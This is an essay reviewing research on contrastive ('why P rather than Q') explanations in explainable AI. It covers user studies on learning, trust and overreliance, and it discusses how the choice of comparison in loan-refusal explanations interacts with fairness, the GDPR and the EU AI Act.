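The philosopher Alexandra Bradner and the psychologist Seth Chin-Parker had already shown that context affects how people explain events. In their 2010 experiments, people watched a sequence of events and explained it. Changing the background conditions changed how often they cited a mechanism and how often they cited a purpose. In van Fraassen's terms, the context had altered the relevance relation. In 2017 Chin-Parker and Bradner argued that people also use context to work out the contrast class. For example, to explain why cutting onions makes us cry, one might compare onions with tomatoes, which don't have this effect. As Besch and Gerstenberg point out, this did not establish which details of the context people rely on.

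Contrast also affects what people learn when they explain something to themselves. Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo reported three experiments on learning through explanation in *The role of explanation in discovery and generalization* (2010). They proposed that explaining makes learners look for patterns that unify many cases, which helps them discover broad rules. Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon replicated the main findings in 2017 but put more emphasis on context. When their participants explained why an item belonged to one category, they implicitly compared it with the other category, even though the question didn't mention it. This comparison affected how well they learned the categories and applied them to new items.

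The two theories predict that people will learn different features. All the beetles in Miller's table of arthropods have six legs and compound eyes, so someone looking for a unifying pattern might well settle on those features. Someone who learns "beetle" alongside "fly" should instead notice the number of eyes, because flies also have six legs and compound eyes. If Chin-Parker and Cantelon are right, that person may later be unsure how to tell a beetle from a spider by its legs. Altenhof and Lupyan (2025), in *The role of contrast in category learning*, start from a similar observation about words. Someone who is told that something is a square also learns that it is not a triangle, and different people may learn the word through different contrasts.

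A contrast can change explanations of simple physics too. *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings* reports an experiment on how people explain why things float. People can explain floating by a property of the object or the liquid, by the relation between them, or by a comparison with another case. Participants could give more than one kind of explanation.

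| Kind of explanation | No contrasting situation | With a contrasting situation |
|---|---|---|
| Property of the object or liquid | 46.1% | 18.5% |
| Relation between them | 32.9% | 19.2% |
| Contrast | 35.5% | 64.4% |

More than a third of the explanations in the first column involved a contrast that nobody had suggested, which supports the view that people often supply a foil themselves. But most of the explanations involved no such contrast, which is some evidence against the stronger claim that people always have a contrast in mind when they answer a "why" question.

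In an experiment reported in *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, showing participants contrasting cases had no effect on their answers. The researchers suspect this was because their question didn't ask about the difference. When a stone breaks a piece of glass but not a steel plate, for example, they expect that asking "why did the glass break, rather than the steel plate?" would lead people to say that glass is more brittle, but they didn't test a question of this kind.

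If they are right, users of a tool that displays "magpie: 12 per cent" beneath the label "crow" may not make the comparison themselves, so the explanation would have to state it.

### A system that predicts the foil

The simplest way to learn the foil is to ask the user. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) object that people tend to dislike getting advice from a program after they have committed to an answer. They also object to the usual alternative, which is to use the label the model nearly chose, because the user may have been thinking of a different one. They therefore trained a second model to predict what a person would choose.

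Their task was to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, does little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys group and indoor activities. The system recommends Pilates and predicts that many people would choose resistance training. It produces its explanation in four steps:

1. **Choose the fact.** The system scores each exercise by how well its intensity, benefits and setting suit the person. It gives each of these features a weight, which the researchers estimated from the choices of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement. The exercise with the highest score is normally the recommendation.
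2. **Predict the foil.** It scores the exercises again, using weights estimated from the unaided choices of ordinary people recruited online. The foil is the exercise with the highest score, leaving out the recommended one.
3. **Find the difference.** It compares the two exercises feature by feature, using the expert's weights.
4. **Write the explanation.** GPT-4, a language model, turns the result into sentences and adds everyday facts, such as that running is good for losing weight.

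The third step is a subtraction:

Δ = **w** ∘ g(x, y<sub>fact</sub>) − **w** ∘ g(x, y<sub>foil</sub>)

Here x is the person, y is an exercise, g lists how well the two match on each feature, and **w** ∘ g multiplies each match by its weight. A positive entry in Δ favours the fact and a negative entry favours the foil. Because the score is a weighted sum, the entries add up exactly to the fact's score minus the foil's, so Δ divides this margin among the features.

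In Natalie's case, the contrastive explanation is that Pilates does more for flexibility, although resistance training may build more muscle. The ordinary explanation is that Pilates suits her fitness, builds strength and flexibility, and usually takes place indoors in a group. All of these reasons are relevant to Natalie, but a person who had resistance training in mind would have to work out which of them counted against it.

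### Effects on learning, accuracy and reliance

Buçinca and colleagues tested the system on 628 people in the United States. Each person did five tasks alone, then 14 tasks with one of five kinds of help, then five more alone. In one group, people made their own choice first and then saw an explanation with that choice as the foil. In another, the system picked the foil at random.

To control the system's mistakes, the researchers made it recommend a wrong exercise in four of the 14 tasks. The mistakes were plausible because the system recommended whichever wrong exercise its model of people ranked highest.

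| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 54% | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, person's own choice as foil | 57% | 43% | 59% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 56% | 47% | 58% |

The figures allow for differences in how well people did on the first five tasks.

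The contrast did help people learn. Those who had seen explanations with a predicted foil later got 47 per cent right on their own, compared with 39 per cent for those who had seen ordinary explanations. The difference is statistically significant but fairly modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. People who had seen ordinary explanations did not learn significantly more than people who had received no help.

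The evidence is weaker on why the predicted foil helped. If it helped by answering the question a person had in mind, then the person's own choice should be the best foil. But people who got explanations based on their own choice did not learn significantly more than the group with ordinary explanations, or significantly less than the group with predicted foils. They also saw fewer contrasts than the predicted-foil group, which complicates the comparison. When their first choice matched the system's, there was nothing to contrast, so they got an ordinary explanation.

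The advantage of a predicted foil over a random one was only marginal (*p* = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise was still a reasonable suggestion for most of the characters, which would not be true of a random medical treatment. They also used one model of the average person, although people's choices varied a great deal, and they expect a model fitted to each user to do better. People may also have learned something from the predicted foil apart from the contrast, namely which wrong answer was popular. This may be useful to know in a test with seven options.

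The kind of explanation made no significant difference to *accuracy* while people had help. All four kinds raised it from 31 per cent to well over 50. The system was right in ten of the 14 tasks, so someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 71 per cent, but people rejected a good deal of correct advice.

Participants also accepted a good deal of bad advice, which researchers call *overreliance*, and contrastive explanations did not reduce it. When the system was wrong, people with help got 14 per cent of the tasks right, compared with 29 per cent for people without it. Buçinca and colleagues had thought that seeing two options might make people more critical, as a second opinion had in some earlier studies. But when the recommendation was wrong, the foil was also wrong and usually worse, so the explanation gave people good reasons to prefer one poor choice to another.

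Making people choose first had reduced overreliance in earlier research, but it didn't here. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation is more persuasive when it addresses the person's own choice, which can cancel the benefit of having thought about the problem beforehand. They also mention a fact-checking experiment in which reading a language model's reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false did reduce people's overreliance on the model's mistakes. Both designs are called contrastive, but only the fact-checking design argued for the foil as well as against it. An explanation that gives only the case for "crow" over "magpie" does little to help a user notice that the bird is a magpie.

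People in this experiment learned which exercises suit which people, and were not tested on how the system worked. In Watson's terms, the explanations were about the world, and they taught people something because the expert's weights were sound and the added facts were true. Goyal and colleagues' experiment likewise used explanations to teach people about the world, in this case how to identify birds.

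The gain may vary between people and may not last. With a predicted foil, people who scored high on a scale of open-minded thinking later got 52 per cent right, compared with 42 per cent for those who scored low. The researchers tested learning only immediately after the tasks, and their participants were not experts.

### Understanding how a system works

An early experiment on understanding seemed to count against contrastive explanations. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami studied programs that respond to sensor readings. They showed more than 200 people examples of what a system did, with automatically generated explanations, and then tested how well the people understood it. Explanations of why the system had behaved in a certain way improved understanding and trust. Explanations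 of why it had not behaved in some other way led to poorer understanding, although people still performed adequately.

This doesn't show whether contrastive explanations help, because "why not Q?" leaves out P. Lipton's theatre example showed that explaining why P happened and why Q didn't is different from explaining why P happened rather than Q. A fairer test would compare "why P?" with "why P rather than Q?".

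According to *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026), Omeiza and colleagues made roughly that comparison with self-driving vehicles. People who read contrastive explanations did not understand the vehicle significantly better than people who read plain "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss. That fits the idea that a contrast helps with a particular decision more than with general understanding. Someone deciding who was at fault needs to know why the vehicle braked late rather than in time, but doesn't need to know everything that influenced its braking.

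Buçinca and colleagues' results on learning and Omeiza and colleagues' results on understanding are therefore compatible. A contrastive explanation leaves out whatever the fact and the foil share, so it should help people choose between similar options, but there is no obvious reason for it to give them a fuller picture of the system.

### Trust and preference

Winikoff's own experiment mainly examined whether people like contrastive explanations and trust the systems that provide them. A BDI agent is a program that selects its actions using stored beliefs, desires and intentions. Its plans form a tree, in which some goals require every step below them and others require only one of several options. In the question "Why did you do A rather than B?", B is the foil. It is valid if the agent could have taken it at one of these choices between options but took another. The question then concerns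 the point in the tree where the paths to A and B separate.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. The difference grew with the size of the problem. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length, however long the full one was.

In an online survey, Winikoff showed people six situations, three involving a robot that makes pancakes and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third got none. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for all six situations and said which they preferred. Winikoff analysed the responses of 104 people.

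People significantly preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others. They had no significant overall preference in the remaining two, though in one of these they split into two camps. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality of the explanations or in whether they thought the level of detail was right. Contrastive explanations are shorter, but it seems that people don't necessarily want the shortest answer.

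Median trust ratings were higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they were 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. The *p*-value for the drone was 0.04, which is not strong evidence in a study with many comparisons. Winikoff had also removed 27 people whose answers to a short question about trust didn't match their answers to a longer set. That is a reasonable way to catch careless participants, but it selects people by the same ratings that the study compares.

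The group that got no explanation did not trust the systems significantly less than either of the other groups. In two of the situations, they were more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read a full explanation. So the advantage of contrastive explanations may be partly that full ones put people off, since a long list of reasons gives readers more to disagree with.

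Higher trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy, and this experiment did not test whether people could tell when it was. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who scored higher on a measure of connection to the AI, which included trust, were more accurate overall but also followed more of its mistakes.

How competent people felt was also almost uncorrelated with how much they learned (0.01). People who saw two options before deciding felt more in control than people who saw only the recommendation. People who had to choose first and then read a criticism of their choice felt less competent, less in control and less connected to the AI than people who saw the same kind of explanation before choosing, although they learned about as much.

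This matters for any tool that gets the foil by asking the user. An earlier study by Thao Le and colleagues, described by Buçinca and colleagues, suggests a way around the problem. Their interface let people try out different hypotheses and see which evidence fitted each, and people seemed to mind this less than a fixed criticism. Such an interface could take the foil from the hypotheses the user chose to explore. Some experts also want contrasts. Maia Jacobs and colleagues found in 2021 that clinicians wanted to know why a system's suggestion differed from the established standard of care, which supplies a foil without anyone having to guess.

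### People and image classifiers

Most of this evidence comes from stories, exercises and robots. For image classifiers, the clearest support for contrasts is a test by Xie and colleagues. Students matched heatmaps to labels far more often with the two-stage contrastive method than with separate heatmaps, but this task doesn't require knowing what the classifier will do next. When Yin and Neubig asked students to predict a language model's choices, naming the foil raised their accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points.

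*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger experiment on prediction, with 1,150 participants and no stated foil. People first studied images together with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs themselves. During the study phase, one group saw real explanations, another saw none, and a third saw heatmaps that marked whatever stood out in the image, without using the classifier. The researchers included the third group because having something extra to look at might itself make people pay closer attention. People shown these uninformative heatmaps were worse at predicting the classifier's outputs than people shown no explanations.

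A contrastive method therefore needs to outperform both an ordinary heatmap and no explanation. The result also raises a concern about guessing the foil. A heatmap for "crow rather than aeroplane" is accurate but nearly uninformative to someone who wants to know about magpies, and it might mislead them in the same way. The experiment could not test this because its explanations did not answer a contrastive question.

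Researchers who develop contrastive methods for images sometimes assume that these methods help users. Schmid and colleagues, who compared teapots with vases, write that recognisable concepts could significantly improve people's trust in explanations, but their tests measured only the length of the explanations.

*Conversational Explanations* (2025) contains a test that could be adapted to check such claims. Participants see five ImageNet photos and three classifiers that give the same labels to all five but have different heatmaps. They then predict which classifier will be the most accurate on other photos. Since the labels don't distinguish the classifiers, anyone who does better than chance must have learned something from the heatmaps. A contrastive version could use three classifiers that all chose "crow" over "magpie" and compare people who see ordinary heatmaps with people who see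 heatmaps of the margin.

Such a version would need to avoid a bias in the test. The researchers picked photos on which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable-looking heatmaps, so participants could succeed by choosing whichever heatmap looked most sensible. This strategy can fail with real classifiers. One that tells crows from magpies by the background can be highly accurate on photos from the same collection, but its heatmaps would look wrong.

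## Choosing the contrast when a decision affects a person

When a decision affects a person, it matters who chooses the foil, even if every available answer is true. A birdwatcher who gets an answer about the wrong foil can ask again, but a rejected loan applicant may use the lender's answer to decide whether to complain, and the lender may prefer that she doesn't.

### One refusal, two comparisons

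Suppose a lender's program gives each applicant points for income and postcode, and approves the loan if the total is at least 10.

| Person | Income points | Postcode points | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 5 | 2 | 7 | refused |
| Neighbour | 9 | 2 | 11 | approved |
| Stranger | 5 | 6 | 11 | approved |

If a program refuses an applicant but approves a neighbour with the same postcode, she can correctly be told that the difference was income. If she asks why it approved a stranger with the same income, the answer is postcode, which is also correct.

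The comparison with the neighbour omits the postcode because a contrastive explanation leaves out whatever the two cases share. This is usually helpful, since an explanation of why a bird is a crow rather than a magpie doesn't need to mention that both have beaks. Here, though, the omitted factor may be the unfair one. People on the applicant's street need 8 points for income, while people on the stranger's street need only 4. The neighbour met the same 8-point requirement, so comparing the applicant with the neighbour can't show that the requirement is higher on their street.

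The lender could choose an even less helpful comparison, with an approved applicant who got 9 points for income and 1 for postcode. The refused applicant's postcode would then look like an advantage.

Naming the foil doesn't solve this, because it leaves open which approved case to compare the applicant with. The program has only two outputs, so the foil of "refused" is always "approved", just as the foil of "wolf" was always "husky". But the applicant could have reached 10 points with 3 more for income, 3 more for postcode, or a mixture of the two.

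Attribution methods face the same choice, as Mittelstadt and colleagues point out. LIME can hide a patch of a photo, but if a program only accepts applications with a valid salary, LIME has to substitute a different salary, and it is unclear which one. In the invented example, substituting the neighbour's figures attributes the whole 4-point gap between the totals to income, while substituting the stranger's figures attributes it all to the postcode.

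One solution is to report what the two cases share as well as how they differ, as Geibinger and colleagues do. Their definition would keep the postcode in the answer about the neighbour, because 5 points for income guarantee a refusal only if the postcode is worth fewer than 5 points.

### A second cause behind the first

An explanation can also omit a cause that would have taken over if the stated one had been absent. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, imagines that a program rejects a loan applicant called P, who is told that the reason was a short employment contract. This explanation is true, but it omits that the program learned from biased records and would have rejected P even with a longer contract, because of P's ethnicity. McDonnell notes that at least Germany and the United States forbid lenders to refuse loans on such grounds, and that the right to an explanation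 is meant to protect people against this abuse.

The example has the same structure as a well-known puzzle about causes. Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's is close behind and would have broken it anyway. Suzy's throw is still the reason the window breaks at that moment rather than a fraction of a second later. P's contract is like Suzy's rock, and P's ethnicity is like Billy's.

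The explanation also wrongly suggests that a longer contract would have got P the loan. McDonnell compares this to the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. If the pigeon pecks at a scarlet patch, the explanation "because it was scarlet" suggests that she would not have pecked at a crimson one. The same explanation would not mislead anyone in a laboratory with only scarlet and transparent patches. Whether an explanation misleads can therefore depend on which alternatives are possible.

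McDonnell's first remedy is to ask why the program rejected P rather than accepting P. The contract can't be the whole answer, because the program would have rejected P even with a longer one. His second remedy, which draws on the philosopher James Woodward, is to state what P would have to change to get the loan. P would need a longer contract and, absurdly, a different ethnicity, so the answer exposes the bias.

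The contrast probably can't do this without the second remedy. A lender could say that P had a short contract and the approved applicants had long ones. Like the wings of Miller's bee, that could be a true answer even though changing the contract alone would not be enough. To prevent this, the explanation has to describe a change that would have led to approval.

An explanation can meet even that requirement without revealing the role of the postcode in the invented rule. Three more points for income would get the applicant her loan, so an explanation that mentions only income meets the requirement. Her postcode only raises the income she needs, whereas P's ethnicity blocks the loan however long the contract is.

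McDonnell's third remedy, saying how *robust* a cause is, works better here. A cause is more robust the more widely its effect would still occur if other circumstances were different. An income worth 5 points is not a very robust cause of refusal, because the program approves people with that income if their postcode is worth 5 or more. A lender who had to report the cause's robustness would have to mention the postcode.

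McDonnell also considers an applicant, Q, who gets a smaller loan on worse terms than hoped. Q might have to reduce outgoings, pay off a debt or extend a contract, and needs to know whether one of these changes is enough or all three are necessary. For a decision like this, the foil should name a particular amount and rate, because a slightly better offer might require only one change, while a much better offer might require all three.

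### The case for contrasts, and its limits

People affected by a decision ask different questions from the people who built the program. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that an engineer may ask whether the system is working as intended, while an applicant may want to know whether the decision was fair or how to succeed with the next application.

"Explaining Explanations in AI" (2019) objects that most explanation methods build a simplified model of the program, which suits neither of the applicant's questions. An expert can use such a model safely by knowing where it stops being accurate, as an engineer does with Newton's physics. An applicant may not know its limits and may mistake it for the program itself.

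They argued that contrastive explanations avoid much of this difficulty. Such an explanation describes another set of data and the result it would have received, and running the program on that data gives the exact result. It also suits the way people explain things to each other, by picking a few causes and discussing them.

To find the alternative data, Mittelstadt and colleagues describe an earlier method of their own, which solves

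arg min<sub>c</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ(f(c) − T)<sup>2</sup> + d(c, x)

Here x is the person's actual data, c is the altered data, f(c) is the program's output for c, and T is the desired output. The weight λ can grow without limit, which forces f(c) to match T. Among the values of c that produce T, the method selects the one closest to x, as measured by d.

The designer's choice of d can determine which causes appear in the explanation. In the invented example, x is (5, 2), f adds the points, and T is 10. If d counts the points changed, (8, 2), (5, 5) and the mixtures between them are all 3 points away, so the method provides no basis for choosing among them. If the designer counts each postcode point double because moving house is difficult, the closest alternative is (8, 2), and the explanation includes only income. If income points count double instead, the closest is (5, 5), and the explanation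 includes only the postcode.

Treating the postcode as hard to change makes sense for someone who wants to know what to do next time. It's a poor choice for someone who wants to know whether the decision was fair, because the law often protects characteristics that people can't easily change.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recognise that a single alternative may be irrelevant to what a person wants to know, such as whether a decision was justifiable. They also warn that whoever gives an explanation may have different aims from whoever receives it. A company that wants its customers' trust could choose explanations that discourage them from challenging its decisions. For example, it might cite an acceptable feature that stands in for a protected one, such as the postcode, which is one of their examples. So even the comparison with the stranger might not reveal the whole problem.

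Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a conversation in which people can dispute whether a decision was justified, supported by records that allow later checks. The applicant could then object that her neighbour was the wrong person to compare her with. But they call the choice of comparison cases "not a straightforward challenge" and don't settle who should make it.

### What EU law requires

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The agency told the customer, identified in court papers as CK, that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According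 to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the information the agency sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what an agency had to tell a woman about an automated decision based on her data. The Court of Justice ruled that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to that data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. This right is mainly meant to help people express their views on an automated decision and contest it.

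Under one paragraph of the February 2025 judgment, a national court in a case like CK's "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently clear to tell the person how far varying her data would have changed the result. This permits a counterfactual explanation but does not require one. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise states only that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

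The Court of Justice of the European Union did not say who chooses which data to vary, and it did not give CK a right to name the comparison. A lender using the invented rule might therefore say only that 3 more points for income would have changed the decision. But the Court also held that the explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the program used. That should oblige the lender to disclose that it used the postcode, even if the lender doesn't say how a different postcode would have affected the decision.

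Comparing someone with a real neighbour raises a privacy problem, because the answer could reveal the neighbour's income. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK, so that she could check its explanation. The Court held that if a company believes an explanation contains other people's protected data or trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or a court. The regulator or court then decides how much the person may see.

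In a non-binding 2024 opinion on the case for the Court of Justice of the European Union, Advocate General J. Richard de la Tour suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help people "by way of comparison". The judgment doesn't repeat this suggestion.

The contrast can often be an invented person instead of a real one. The lender could run its program on an invented applicant with the same income and a postcode worth 6 points, and the answer would be the same as for the stranger. But an invented case can't show that the lender used this program to make the decision. A regulator would need records of real decisions to check that. In CK's case, there was doubt about whether the agency's explanation matched what it had done.

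The EU's 2024 AI Act gives another right to an explanation to people significantly affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". In *The Right to Explanation*, Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) criticise the law for not specifying what an explanation must contain or how detailed it must be. They would include the data that most influenced the decision and an account of its causes, adapted to what the person already knows.

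The phrase "main elements" is vague, but it could protect people against a badly chosen contrast. If someone's postcode doubles the income points they need, it is surely a main element of the refusal, whichever approved applicant the lender compares them with.

### Who should choose

Letting the applicant name the comparison is the most direct way to answer the question she has in mind, and it takes the choice away from the lender. However, she can ask only about factors she knows or suspects the program uses. Dirutigliano and Baldini mention research that found a negative correlation between dog ownership and creditworthiness. Few people would think to ask why a lender refused them but approved someone without a dog. People are also likely to know how their neighbours and colleagues fared, so they may compare themselves with people who share the factor that counted against them.

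If the system predicts the comparison, the applicant doesn't have to know what to ask. Predicted comparisons helped people learn in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but nobody there had a decision to contest. In lending, even an accurate prediction could work against some applicants. If most applicants want advice for next time, the system will give explanations about income, including to those who suspect unfair treatment. A lender could also defend an evasive comparison as an honest guess about what the applicant wanted to know.

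Always giving the applicant several comparisons relies less on what she knows. For the invented rule, two comparisons would be enough, one changing only her income and the other changing only her postcode. But more comparisons make the explanation longer, and much of the appeal of contrastive explanations is that they are short. A program with ten factors allows ten comparisons that change one factor and 45 that change two. A lender could also choose several harmless comparisons, so a regulator or another outside body would have to set the rule for choosing them.

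Changing one factor at a time would not reveal the problem in McDonnell's example. The program would still reject P if only the contract were longer or only P's ethnicity were different, so it might look as if neither factor mattered. If no single change leads to approval, the system should report this to the person and test changing two factors together.

A comparison can vary only the information the program receives. If the program doesn't receive an applicant's ethnicity, the comparison can't vary it, even if the postcodes the program uses closely follow ethnic lines. Finding such a pattern requires data on many applicants, and whether the postcode is an acceptable reason is a question of justification.

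The best policy probably combines a fixed minimum set of comparisons with a right to ask for more. The lender would have to report every factor that could have changed the decision by itself, or the smallest combinations if none could. It would have to include factors that people can't change, because the comparisons are meant to test the decision as well as to give advice. The applicant, knowing which factors the program had used, could then ask for a comparison of her own. The system could still predict which comparison she most wanted, but only to decide which to show her first.
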